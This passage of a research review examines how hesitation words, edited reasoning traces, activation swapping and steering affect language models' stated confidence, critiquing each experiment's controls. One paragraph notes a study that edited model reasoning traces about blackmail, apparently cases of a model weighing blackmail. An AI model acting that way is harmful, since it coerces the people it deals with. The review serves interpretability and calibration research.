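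As in the reader test, the correlation could arise because a hard question leads to both the doubts and the low confidence.

### Cutting the trace at each hesitation

Yang and colleagues tested whether hesitations in a trace affect confidence, using the Qwen3-VL and VL-Calibration models from their masking experiment. They searched the traces for phrases such as "wait", "hmm", "actually", "let me recheck" and "I made a mistake". For each hesitation, they made two shortened traces, one ending just before it and the other at the end of the sentence or at the next hesitation, whichever came first. They then added the model's original final answer to each shortened trace and obtained the expected confidence μ. They argued that confidence should be lower with the longer trace if the model took its own doubts into account.

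| | Qwen3-VL 4B | VL-Calibration 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with at least one hesitation | 22.5% | 57.2% |
| Hesitations after which confidence changed by 0.02 or less | 78.5% | 49.0% |

Yang and colleagues found no systematic fall in confidence in either model. In the example they print, the base model's reasoning contains six hesitations, but its confidence stays within a narrow band, and its final answer is wrong with a stated confidence of 9 out of 10.

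That is good evidence against the simple idea that each "wait" slightly lowers the model's confidence. Many deductions could each be smaller than the 0.02 threshold and still add up to a large one, but they would have produced a systematic fall in confidence.

It is weaker evidence that the models ignore doubt, because the later cut usually comes too soon. After "Wait, let me recheck the angle", for example, the cut falls before the model has done the check, so it has not yet found any error. A careful reader might reasonably wait for the result, then lower their confidence if the recheck turns up an error and raise it if the angle was right. *SELFDOUBT* counts "let me check" as evidence for the answer, while Yang and colleagues expect "let me recheck" to lower confidence.

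Models sometimes express hesitation after they have reached a solution. Hwang and colleagues cut traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B at many points and calculated the probability of the correct numerical answer at each. The probability often jumped at one point instead of rising steadily. Before the jump, the model used "wait" to reconsider its approach. After the jump, it used "wait" to review the solution it had already reached, which need not reduce its confidence.

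Holding the final answer fixed can also hide the effect of doubt on confidence. Suppose a model calculates an area of 12, writes "wait, I misread the length" and ends up with 15. Yang and colleagues would insert 15 after cutting the trace just before the doubt, and again after cutting it just after. Confidence in 15 should be low at the first cut, where the trace supports 12, and rise at the second, where the model has questioned 12. Doubt should lower confidence in the final answer only if the trace had already reached that answer. Because a trace can contain both kinds of doubt, a model that responded sensibly to each could still show no systematic fall in confidence.

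Cancellation can't explain why most of the base model's individual changes were tiny. They might be tiny because its confidence is generally close to the top of the scale, where there is little room to rise. They are also hard to interpret without a comparison with sentences that contain no hesitation. If confidence changed by 0.02 or less across 95% of those sentences, compared with 78.5% of hesitations, then hesitations would have an unusually large effect, but if the figure were 78.5% for both, hesitations would have no special effect. Making the same cuts around randomly chosen sentences at similar positions would settle this.

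The hesitations are also unevenly distributed across traces. Of the 904 base-model traces with a hesitation, 160 (18%) contained at least ten, and these supplied at least 32% of the hesitations. A model that writes "wait" for the tenth time may be repeating the same reasoning, and the tenth "wait" adds little information to the ninth.

The difference between the two models fits poorly with the claim that calibration training makes confidence more independent of the trace. Confidence moved by more than 0.02 after 51% of the calibrated model's hesitations, but after only 21.5% of the base model's. This doesn't prove that the calibrated model responds better to doubt, because its lower confidence has more room to change and Yang and colleagues used only its reasoning score here.

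A more informative version would place the later cut where the recheck ends and separate rechecks that confirmed the earlier result from those that overturned it. It would also record whether the trace had already reached the final answer. Confidence should then rise after some hesitations and fall after others, whereas it would do neither if hesitations had no effect on it.

### Telling a model to avoid certain phrases

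An experimenter can also stop a model from writing words of doubt. Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, looked for phrases associated with high or low confidence, then told the models not to use some of them. They ran nine models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions.

The experiment measures confidence as the likelihood of an answer token, so it is only indirect evidence about stated confidence. The researchers added "So, the answer is" to the end of each trace and calculated the probability of each option. They chose this measure partly because asking the model to state its confidence had worked poorly in preliminary tests.

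To find the phrases, they counted every sequence of one to five words in the traces and fitted a linear model that predicts confidence from the counts. With $y_i$ for the confidence after trace $i$, $f_i$ for its phrase counts (rescaled so that long traces don't dominate) and $D$ for the number of traces, the fitted weights minimise

$$\frac{1}{2D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\bigl(y_i - f_i^{\top}\beta\bigr)^2 + \lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$$

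The last term is a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero, so only the more useful phrases remain. A positive weight means traces with the phrase tend to end in higher confidence.

Many of the phrases with large weights have little to do with doubt. In the DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen, "looking options" and "options answer" had positive weights, and "km upstream" and "pythagorean theorem" had negative ones. The phrases look clipped because the method drops common words. The regression covers reading comprehension and mathematics together, so a weight may just reflect the kind of question. The positive phrases also tend to occur where a model is comparing or naming the answer options, which makes an option easy to predict, as Welch and colleagues described.

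Some words of doubt went with higher confidence and others with lower. Ozaki and colleagues write that "perhaps" goes with higher confidence in both distilled DeepSeek models, but as a single word it has a strongly negative weight in both of their lists. "Wait" had a positive weight in the model distilled into Llama, and "maybe" had a large negative weight in Phi-4. The same phrase often had opposite weights in different models, and the researchers conclude that no phrase reliably raises or lowers confidence everywhere.

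They then told each model to avoid the five phrases most strongly associated with high confidence and had it answer every question again. In another condition, which they call injection, they told each model to use those phrases.

| Model | ECE: normal → phrases suppressed | Accuracy: normal → phrases suppressed | ECE with phrases injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (Qwen) | 0.334 → 0.318 | 62.7% → 63.0% | 0.312 |
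| DeepSeek R1 (Llama) | 0.245 → 0.079 | 62.0% → 25.1% | 0.267 |
| Qwen3 | 0.198 → 0.166 | 75.9% → 82.6% | 0.167 |
| Nemotron | 0.415 → 0.334 | 51.0% → 55.3% | 0.409 |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 0.199 → 0.194 | 79.5% → 73.4% | 0.209 |
| GPT-oss | 0.191 → 0.191 | 78.3% → 79.5% | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.121 → 0.146 | 38.2% → 28.2% | 0.148 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.329 → 0.205 | 27.4% → 50.1% | 0.245 |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 → 0.128 | 66.0% → 65.4% | 0.132 |

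ECE fell in seven of the nine models. The abstract's claim that this happened "without drops in performance" is true of some models but badly wrong for others. Accuracy fell by 6 points in Phi-4, 10 in Llama 3.3 and 37 in the DeepSeek model distilled into Llama.

That last model has the largest proportional improvement in ECE, but its accuracy of 25.1% is about what guessing would give. Its average confidence can't have been higher than 0.33 (0.251 + 0.079). The instruction evidently ruined its ability to answer, and it became well calibrated because it was guessing and its confidence was low to match.

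Qwen2.5 has the opposite problem, because its accuracy started near chance, at 27.4%. Something was probably wrong with the original prompt or its output format, and suppression may have helped by accidentally fixing it. Phi-4 mini is the best evidence for the method, since its ECE fell by more than half while its accuracy hardly changed. But its Brier score worsened from 0.640 to 0.720, which is hard to reconcile with the lower ECE and an AUROC that rose from 0.509 to 0.711.

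The injection results are stronger evidence against the causal claim. If these phrases cause overconfidence, telling a model to use them should raise its ECE. Ozaki and colleagues added this condition to test whether it would, but ECE fell in five of the nine models. In Qwen3, telling the model to use the phrases had almost exactly the same effect as telling it to avoid them. In the DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen, telling it to use them lowered ECE more than telling it to avoid them did.

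When opposite instructions produce the same result, the cause is probably something they share. Both instructions add a list of phrases to the prompt and make the model reason again from the beginning. A control prompt with an instruction to avoid five irrelevant words would show how much of the improvement comes from these shared features.

An instruction also leaves the model free to disobey or to express the same thing another way. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) is stricter and makes the probability of banned words practically zero at every step of generation. The list includes "wait", "hmm" and "maybe", but also "but", "other", "now" and "any", so a change under this ban need not come from the loss of doubt either. The paper uses the ban to shorten reasoning, but an experimenter could also use it to test confidence by restricting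 the list to hedges and lifting the ban before asking for a rating. The model would still write a new trace, so the result would be a total effect.

### Confidence at the moment of a mistake

*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) added expressions of confidence, including words of doubt, to factual statements rather than reasoning traces. Adding "possibly" improved calibration more consistently than adding phrases like "I'm 0% confident", whose effects varied by model.

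In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) inserted words of doubt into models' reasoning, but first measured how much doubt models express on their own when they make a mistake. Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4 (14.7 billion parameters) solved mathematics problems step by step. After each step, they wrote one percentage for their confidence in that step and another for their confidence that everything so far was correct.

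Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first error in each solution, with the correct solution provided and the percentages removed. On 100 flawed solutions from a public benchmark, it found the exact step in 85. It also agreed with Theron's reading on 28 of 30 traces from the experiment. Theron kept only problems that a model solved in some attempts and failed in others, which left 2,017 traces with an error.

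| | Qwen | Llama | Mistral | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the solution so far, at the first error | 95.1% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Errors at which this confidence fell by 10 points or more | 1.6% | 8.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Within-position AUROC | 0.537 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.500 |

The models gave almost no sign that anything had gone wrong. The AUROC needs to be corrected for step number because every step from the first error onwards counts as off track, so later steps are more likely to be off track whatever the model writes. Step number alone gave an AUROC of about 0.7. When Theron compared only steps with the same number, the AUROC was close to chance.

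The percentages are also inconsistent with each other. If each of five steps has a 95% chance of being right given that the earlier ones are right, the chance that all five are right is 77%. But the models gave nearly the same percentage for the whole solution as for the latest step.

Theron offers three possible explanations. A model that has just asserted something may tend to continue as if it were true. These models may be unable to recognise such errors. Or they may register an error internally but fail to express it as a percentage, which would fit the probe results of Goel and colleagues. A fourth possibility is that the models copy their earlier percentages. Each new percentage follows a column of others in the same format, nearly all of them 95% or higher, so another high number is the easiest to predict. Hiding the earlier percentages from the model would test this.

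### Writing a low confidence into the trace

Theron then cut flawed solutions just after the first error and set both percentages to 95%, 50% or 10%. Another condition kept the model's own percentages and added the sentence "Wait, I think Step k contains an error" after them, where k was the number of the step. The model continued from there eight times under each condition. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

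| Model | 95% | 50% | 10% | "Wait, I think…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 21.2% | 25.9% | 27.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama | 10.6% | 16.1% | 20.8% | 35.2% |
| Mistral | 4.7% | 7.8% | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 23.0% | 24.5% | 43.0% |

Writing 10% instead of 95% raised the share of right answers in every model, by between 3.7 and 22.5 percentage points. The comparison is clean because the texts differ only in the numbers. Phi-4's gain was the largest but is the least certain, since it had only 25 flawed solutions to continue from. In three of the models, 50% worked nearly as well as 10%, so these models seem to respond more to whether the number is clearly below the usual level than to its exact size. The sentence worked better than any number, but it also revealed that there was an error and where it was.

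Most ablations in the earlier sections change the trace and measure the effect on stated confidence. Theron's insertion does the reverse, changing the stated confidence and measuring the effect on the reasoning that follows. It shows that a confidence statement in the middle of a trace can influence the rest of the solution, but it doesn't show what determines that statement. In these models, the stated number strongly affected the later text but was nearly useless as a report on the earlier text.

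Theron also wrote low percentages after correct steps, which made the models abandon valid reasoning. Accuracy fell most in Llama, from 76.2% to 53.4%, when the prompt told it to re-examine its work whenever its confidence in the solution so far was below 50%.

Someone who wanted to use this technique would need a monitor that flags suspicious steps, and some of the flags would be wrong. If a low percentage gains $g$ points after a flawed step and loses $l$ points after a sound one, the share of flags that must be correct for the method to break even is

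$$\pi^* = \frac{l}{g+l}$$

| Model | Gain | Loss | Break-even | Gain with instruction | Loss with instruction | Break-even with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 6.3 | 3.5 | 35.8% | 15.0 | 5.8 | 27.7% |
| Llama | 10.2 | 13.0 | 56.0% | 15.9 | 22.8 | 58.9% |
| Mistral | 3.7 | 7.6 | 67.3% | 2.5 | 11.0 | 81.4% |
| Phi-4 | 22.5 | 18.1 | 44.6% | 35.0 | 9.1 | 20.5% |

The models can't supply such flags through their own percentages, which hardly ever fall and barely distinguish sound steps from flawed ones.

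The models also seem to act on inserted doubt without checking whether it is justified. With the instruction to re-examine, a 10% tag made Llama write words such as "wait", "mistake" or "recalculate" in 92.3% of continuations after an error and 91.7% after a correct step. For Phi-4, the figure was 83.5% in both cases. Many of the continuations from correct steps still ended in the right answer.

These are fairly small chat models, and Theron cautions that the results may not hold for much larger ones or for models trained to reason at length.

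### Why doubt can steer reasoning without lowering confidence

Hedges predict errors in *SELFDOUBT*, but the confidence of Theron's models barely changes when they make an error. The results differ partly because *SELFDOUBT* compares different questions, and a model may hedge throughout a question it finds difficult without noticing the step where it goes wrong. Theron tests whether models notice that step, on problems that each model can sometimes solve. How a model expresses confidence also matters. "Maybe" and "wait" are part of how a reasoning model works through a problem, whereas Theron's models had to add a percentage to every step in a fixed format.

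The cuts and the insertions measure different effects of doubt. Yang and colleagues looked for an immediate change in the rating and mostly found little, whereas Theron looked at what the model wrote next and found a considerable change. Both results make sense if a written doubt affects confidence mainly through the outcome of a check that it prompts. A cut after one sentence would miss that effect, but an edit to the whole trace could capture it.

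Theron's continuations could show whether this happens. The models kept writing percentages after every later step, so the data already contain the confidence that followed each inserted 10%. If confidence returned to 95% at the next step whether or not the model had corrected its error, the doubt would have changed the reasoning without a lasting effect on confidence. If confidence stayed low until the model had found the mistake, it would depend on the trace as a reader would hope.

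Models also seldom express doubt when they should, and training may help with this. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes models trained to write a dedicated uncertainty marker during their reasoning. The researchers caution that the marker is not the complete causal mechanism, because the computation behind it is spread over the whole trace. Deleting the marker would therefore remove the visible sign of doubt but might leave much of that computation in place.

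## What else the confidence statement draws on

Editing the trace controls what the model can read, but not everything it computes from that text. A model turns each token into activations, long lists of numbers that it updates layer by layer and can use when processing later tokens. If the experimenter hides the trace after the model has answered, as in masking, the activations at the answer may still contain information from it. The activations can also change when the trace doesn't, because they depend on the rest of the prompt too.

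Researchers therefore examine and alter the activations directly. They use linear probes to make predictions from a weighted sum of activations. In activation swapping, they copy the activations at one token in one question to the same place in another and check whether the output changes with them. In steering, they add a fixed direction to the activations, such as the average difference between high-confidence and low-confidence cases, and measure how much the output changes.

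### A signal that forms once the answer exists

All three methods support the finding by Kumaran and colleagues that Gemma 3 27B stores information about its confidence at the newline token just after the answer. On trivia questions, a probe at that token explained about 75% of the variance in stated confidence, compared with about 20% at the last token before the answer.

Another analysis in the same paper implies a lower figure for the newline, possibly because the probes had different settings. Six measures of answer-token likelihood explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and the newline's activations added 38 percentage points, for a total of 48%. Both figures for the newline are well above 20%, and the second analysis shows that stated confidence reflects much more than answer-token likelihood.

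The token after the newline also contained information about confidence, yet steering there had no effect, so probes alone can't show which information the model uses. To test causation, the researchers replaced the newline activations in 400 high-confidence and 400 low-confidence trials with activations from donor questions. Some donors had the opposite confidence level. Others had the same level and served as controls, because any foreign activations might disturb the model. The donor questions and their answers were similar in length to those they replaced.

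Swaps from low-confidence donors lowered the grade and swaps from high-confidence donors raised it, even though the prompt still contained the original question and answer. Both changed the grade more than same-level swaps did. The effect was largest at layer 26 of 62. Swaps at the token after the newline had no such effect.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that, after producing an answer, the model makes and stores a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Steering supports this timing because it changed confidence when applied at the newline but not at the last token before the answer.

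It is less certain what the evaluation consists of. Low-confidence donors probably came from harder questions with less familiar answers, so the swaps could have transferred information about difficulty or familiarity instead of a judgement of fit. Swapping between two answers to the same question would at least remove the differences in difficulty.

### What happens when there is a trace

The main experiments had no trace, but Kumaran and colleagues repeated several of them on the reasoning model Magistral Small 24B. They tested only short traces, with at most 1,024 tokens for the trace and answer together, and the questions were again trivia. Magistral also chose "Almost certain" about 92% of the time, which left few low grades to study.

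In one experiment, the researchers replaced the input at every token of the question, trace and answer with uninformative averages. Restoring the original activations at the newline after the answer then recovered a substantial part of the original confidence, while restoring them at the next token did not. Swapping activations between questions at the newline also shifted the stated confidence, mainly when a low-confidence question received activations from a high-confidence one.

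But wiping only the newline changed Magistral's confidence no more than wiping the token after it. In Gemma, wiping the newline had disrupted the grade. So in Magistral, the newline was enough to carry a good deal of the confidence, but it wasn't necessary.

According to the probes, the trace's last token contained about as much information about the later grade as the newline did, so the model could have taken its confidence directly from the end of the trace when the newline was wiped. Wiping both at once would test this.

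### Does the signal follow the right answer or the model's own?

An evaluation made after the answer could still be a poor guide to whether the answer is right. *Wired for Overconfidence* looked for the components that raise confidence in wrong answers in two chat models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models answered factual questions without a trace and then gave a confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers measured how strongly a model leaned towards high numbers:

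$$L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal{H}} z_c - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal{L}} z_c$$

Here $z_c$ is the model's raw score for the first token of the number $c$, before it converts scores into probabilities. The set $\mathcal{H}$ contains six numbers from 70 to 99, and $\mathcal{L}$ contains six from 0 to 30.

They replaced the model's wrong answer with the right one and traced the change in $L$ back to individual components. Most of the components that mattered were in the middle and late layers, and they were largely the same across question sets. Cutting 3,000 of the more than half a million connections removed 74% to 79% of the model's tendency towards high numbers.

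These components seem to carry useful information as well as inflate confidence. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, replacing the activations of ten components in Llama with their averages cut ECE from 0.570 to 0.018 and brought the Brier score to 0.161. Moderate steering of the same components gave a worse ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146). The answers were the same in both conditions, so confidence must have separated right answers from wrong ones less well with averaged activations than with steering.

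A control experiment tested whether the components respond to truth. In the researchers' example, the model is asked what Henry Feilden's occupation was and wrongly answers "architect". The table gives the average change in $L$ for Qwen on PopQA when the researchers replaced the answer with something else.

| Replacement | Example | Change in $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | politician | −8.50 |
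| Right answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

A plausible wrong answer lowered the model's leaning towards high confidence almost as much as the right one did. The differences between the rows are small by the paper's own standard, since another control gives −7.07 for what appears to be the same condition as the first row. The researchers conclude that the model is confident in what it said, whether or not that is true.

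That conclusion fits these questions, but the researchers had selected them because the right answer sharply lowered confidence. A separate group contained questions on which the right answer raised confidence, and none of the ten most important components for that group were among the first group's ten. Also, a model that has wrongly stored Feilden as an architect should give low confidence to "politician", "priest" and "board game" alike. The control therefore can't distinguish a bias toward the model's own answer from a genuine evaluation based on a false memory, and neither would help a user identify wrong answers.

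### Separate directions for confidence and accuracy

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) used two probes to compare a model's internal signals for accuracy and confidence. One probe predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and the other predicted the confidence it stated. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes reached an R² of 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for confidence. The two probes' weight vectors were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine below 0.04. Miao and Ungar infer that the model has information about its accuracy but doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

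Orthogonal weights are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Two probes with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ give readings whose correlation also depends on $\Sigma$, the covariance of the activations:

$$\text{corr} = \frac{w_1^{\top}\Sigma w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^{\top}\Sigma w_1)(w_2^{\top}\Sigma w_2)}}$$

If one probe reads only the first activation and the other reads only the second, the cosine similarity between the probes is zero, but their readings still correlate at 0.9 if the two activations do.

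The result also varies with the method. When Miao and Ungar used the difference between average activations in high and low cases instead of probe weights, the cosine between confidence and accuracy reached 0.26. But they also compared ten directions for each signal, and these were about as far apart as random ones, which supports their view.

Steering a model's internal state along the confidence direction can shift its stated confidence a long way without any edit to the text. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence was 45 out of 100 without steering, 18 with strong downward steering and 86 with strong upward steering. Directions derived from MATH also shifted stated confidence on other question sets.

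None of these confidence ratings came after a reasoning trace. The main confidence prompt told the model not to solve the problem. In another condition, the model had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one response, and the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but the prompt they print asks for the rating before the solution. The written reasoning didn't exist yet when the model gave its rating, so it can't have changed the activations, though the instruction to solve the problem may have.

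These ratings also show that a model can state a confidence with no answer to evaluate, so stated confidence can't come only from the post-answer evaluation that Kumaran and colleagues found.

### Standing by an answer

If stated confidence follows the model's attachment to its answer, it should predict whether the model will later stand by that answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* tested this in two stages. A model answered a question and stated its confidence. It then saw its answer again and decided whether to commit to it, in which case the answer would supposedly go to a user, or to say "I don't know". The main measure was how much better confidence predicted this decision than it predicted correctness:

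$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The experiment tested four reasoning models, including Kimi K2 Think and GPT-oss-120B, on four benchmarks of varying difficulty. The models could read their own traces both when they stated their confidence and when they decided. The gap was positive in 15 of the 16 model-benchmark pairs, with a median of +0.16. Four models without reasoning traces showed a similar gap.

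A perfectly calibrated model can have a positive gap, so a gap isn't a fault in itself. Suppose such a model states 0.9 for half of its answers and 0.6 for the other half, and commits only to those at 0.9. Its confidence predicts whether it commits with an AUROC of 1. It predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70, because some answers at 0.9 are wrong and most at 0.6 are right. The gap is therefore +0.30.

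To address this problem, the paper adds a test on the models without traces, subtracting the part of stated confidence that answer-token likelihood can predict. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64 for verbal grades, but didn't predict correctness (0.49). According to the paper, random noise in an honest estimate would predict neither, so the remainder must be a separate component of commitment.

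That inference has a gap because, in the paper's own account of an honest estimate, the model abstains when its stated confidence falls below a threshold. An estimate that happened to be too low would therefore make the model abstain. This noise would predict the decision but not correctness, which is the observed pattern. The safer conclusion is that part of the stated number predicts whether the model will abstain but adds no information about whether its answer is right.

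This test is even less decisive for the reasoning models. Answer-token likelihood was available for only seven of the 16 combinations, and in those seven, correctness typically explained less than 1% of its variance. Because likelihood tracks correctness so weakly, subtracting it removes little of an honest estimate of correctness. The two stages also share a trace, and a trace full of unresolved doubts might both lower the stated confidence and lead the model to abstain, without any separate state of commitment. Hiding the trace at one of the stages would show how much of the agreement it produces.

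Activations provide better evidence of a link between confidence and commitment, though again without traces. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe just after the answer predicted, with an AUROC of about 0.94, whether the model would later abstain, even though the model had not yet seen that it could. The equivalent probe for correctness reached about 0.66. Some difference is expected, because the decision depends on the model's own activations, while correctness also depends on facts the model may not have. But the paper also reports that steering Gemma 4 along a direction specific to stated confidence changed its later decisions, so stated confidence and the decision to abstain seem to share part of their internal cause.

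### The same trace in a different context

Text irrelevant to the question can also raise stated confidence. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, mainly studied how such text shortens reasoning. In one experiment, they put passages from Shakespeare's plays before mathematics problems from MATH-500. In another, the problem followed an exchange about a different problem.

The confidence test used finished traces from Qwen3-32B with the last 64 tokens removed. The same text was placed in different contexts, and the model was asked for a confidence rating in each. The table shows how often it gave the highest rating.

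| Context in which the model wrote the trace | Problem alone | 128 tokens of irrelevant text | 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text | Earlier exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| Irrelevant text | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% | 64.4% |
| Earlier exchange | 46.8% | 55.5% | 86.7% | 70.5% |

The written reasoning is the same across each row, so its wording can't explain the changes. The 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text raised the share of top ratings by 28 percentage points for traces the model wrote with the problem alone, and by 44 points for traces it wrote after irrelevant text. However, the model computed new activations for the trace in each context, and these could differ throughout.

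The columns show that the trace, or at least the solution it was heading towards, still affected confidence. When the model saw only the problem and the trace, it gave the top rating 62.0% of the time to traces written with the problem alone and 41.2% of the time to traces written after irrelevant text, an odds ratio of 2.3. With 16,000 irrelevant tokens in view, the ratio was only 1.6, so the long context also made confidence less sensitive to which trace the model was rating.

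Top confidence ratings for 90% of traces in this experiment could be more accurate than top ratings for 62%, because MATH-500 is easy for current reasoning models. In the same paper, a model with 7 billion parameters got 95% of it right.

The long irrelevant text also changed what the model wrote next. When Rodionov and colleagues let the model continue the shortened traces for another 64 tokens, it finished its reasoning in 46% of cases with the irrelevant text and 21% without it. With the text, it also wrote "wait" and "maybe" less than half as often. Context may therefore raise confidence in two ways, by changing how the model rates a given trace and by leading it to write fewer checks in its own traces.

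### Commitment to the answer, or a stored summary of the trace

Stated confidence may mostly reflect how committed the model is to its answer. Alternatively, the model may store a summary of the trace near the answer and base its confidence on that. Both explanations could be partly true, since the summary might mainly record how settled the answer is, but they lead to different predictions about how editing the text would affect stated confidence.

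| Edit | If confidence reads commitment | If it reads a stored summary |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the trace only while the model writes its rating | Little change | Little change, because the summary already exists |
| Hide the trace from the answer onwards | Little change if the model would stand by the answer anyway | A change that depends on what the trace contained |
| Remove the counter-evidence and rerun the model on the new text | A rise only if the model becomes more committed | A rise, because the model builds a new summary |
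| Add an error but keep the answer | Little change | A fall if the model notices the error |

The first edit can't distinguish between the readings. The third resembles the linear rewrites by Yoon and colleagues, which appear to have raised confidence considerably while hardly changing accuracy. The summary reading predicts this result, but the commitment reading can explain it only by adding that a one-sided trace makes a model more committed. That addition could explain every result unless experimenters measure commitment separately, for example by checking whether the model stands by the answer after the edit.

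For models that answer without a trace, the evidence better supports the commitment reading, though a mistaken belief that the answer is right would look much the same. For reasoning models, the summary reading has somewhat more support. Magistral's activations contained more information about its later grade as the trace went on, and the newline after the answer could carry much of its confidence alone. But because that newline comes after the answer, its activations might reflect little besides the answer.

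Activation swapping could test this more directly. An experimenter would take two traces that reach the same answer to the same question, one with unresolved doubts and one without, and exchange only the activations at the newline. If the rating followed the donor, those activations would have to contain information from the trace, because the question and answer would be identical.

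## How these ablations mislead, and the controls that would catch it

Confidence can change after an edit for reasons unrelated to the removed passage, and it can stay the same even though the passage mattered. Both problems probably affect the experiments described so far. Most of the controls that would catch them take little extra work because they reuse existing traces and answers.

### Text the model would not have written

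A model reads an edited trace as its own earlier reasoning, but the edit may contain wording the model would almost never produce. The model may ignore this wording, which makes the effect look too small, or react to how strange it is, which makes the effect look too large. The traces in which Yang and colleagues hid 75% of the tokens at random are an extreme example, and GPT-4.1's rewrites are a milder one.

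The model that writes the traces can also affect a comparison between the models being tested. Yang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-72B to write the sound traces in TGS-Bench, their collection of sound and flawed traces, then rebuilt 5,300 matched records with smaller generators. The average fall in confidence after a mistake was always less than 0.1. At the 8B size, confidence fell more in the base model than in the calibrated one with every generator. At 4B, it fell more in the base model by 0.006 with the 72B generator and by 0.017 with a 32B one, but with a 7B generator it fell more in the calibrated model, by 0.006. All three generators belong to one model family, so this check varies the generator's size more than its style.

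A coherence filter tries to exclude strange edits. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, put one error into a trace, for example by changing "15 × 2 = 30 eggs" to 32. They kept the edited version only if its length differed by at most two tokens and its perplexity was at most 1.5 times that of the original. For a text of $n$ tokens $s_1,\dots,s_n$, perplexity is

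$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac1n\sum_{l=1}^{n}\ln P(s_l \mid s_{<l})\Bigr)$$

so it is high when the model finds the text surprising. Ye and colleagues computed it with the model under test, which is the right choice, because what matters is what that model finds strange.

The limit becomes looser as the text gets longer. A perplexity ratio of 1.5 allows the edited version to be $1.5^n$ times less probable than the original, where $n$ is the number of tokens. That is a factor of 58 for a step of ten tokens, but about $4\times10^{17}$ for a trace of 100 tokens, so a single absurd word would pass. Experimenters should therefore compute the ratio over only the edited passage and the few tokens after it. Ye and colleagues allowed a ratio of 3.5 for their other two tasks, which involve logic and bracket matching.

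A very strict filter on improbable edits would make the experiment understate how much the model relies on its trace. A model that can do arithmetic assigns "15 × 2 = 32" a low probability because it is wrong, so the filter would exclude such errors and leave mainly those the model fails to detect. A better control is to compare each error with a harmless edit that raises perplexity by the same amount. Ye and colleagues used harmless paraphrases as controls but didn't apply the filter to them, so the two kinds of edit may differ in how improbable they are.

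The alternative is to have the model write the replacement at the point where it will go. *Thought Branches* inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into traces about blackmail. Handwritten sentences had no effect on the neighbouring text in 24.5% of cases, compared with 27.6% for sentences the same model had written in another context and 11.4% for sentences it wrote at the insertion point. A sentence in the model's own style evidently also has to fit its place. Part of the difference may come from content, though, since a sentence written for a particular situation can give more specific reasons than a general one.

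### Edits that change several things at once

When Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 straighten a trace, the rewrite was shorter, had fewer hedges, left out the evidence against the answer and used GPT-4.1's wording. Any of these changes could have raised the tested model's confidence.

Random deletion controls for length. The experimenter removes the same number of tokens from elsewhere in the trace, in whole sentences so that the text stays readable, and averages the results over several random selections. If the edit masks tokens instead, as *The Cost of Reasoning* does with answer mentions, the control is a random mask of the same size. A sham rewrite, which changes only the wording, controls for the editor's style.

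Ye and colleagues' edit also combines two changes, because they dropped all the text after the error. They measured the margin $L$ by which the model's raw score for the right answer exceeded its score for the best wrong one, and reported the percentage by which $L$ fell. This is a measure of answer-token likelihood, not stated confidence, but the problem would be the same for either. The total fall is

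$$L_{\text{full}} - L_{\text{error, cut}} = \bigl(L_{\text{full}} - L_{\text{cut}}\bigr) + \bigl(L_{\text{cut}} - L_{\text{error, cut}}\bigr)$$

where $L_{\text{cut}}$ is the margin after a cut at the same place without an error. Only the last bracket is the effect of the error. On GSM8K, the margin fell by about 96% in two of the three models, but an early cut also removes the calculation that produces the answer, so much of this fall might have occurred without any error.

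The researchers acknowledge that their design mixes these effects. They conclude that reasoning steps matter most 70–85% of the way through the trace and contribute little afterwards. But in their table that point ranges from 63% to 100%, and for two of the three models on the logic task it is the last step. Cutting each trace without adding an error would show how much of the pattern comes from the missing text.

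### Passages that can replace each other

If two passages give the same reason for an answer, deleting one at a time can miss their effect because the other remains. The trace about the Order of the Elephant, for example, twice mentions remembering a Danish context. Such overlap may also explain why wiping Magistral's stored activations just after the answer had little specific effect.

The control is to remove the passages separately and then together. With $C$ for stated confidence and $A$ and $B$ for the passages, the interaction is

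$$I = C_{\text{without both}} - C_{\text{without }A} - C_{\text{without }B} + C_{\text{with both}}$$

If removing either memory alone leaves confidence at 0.85, but removing both lowers it to 0.65, then each single removal has an effect of zero and the interaction is −0.20.

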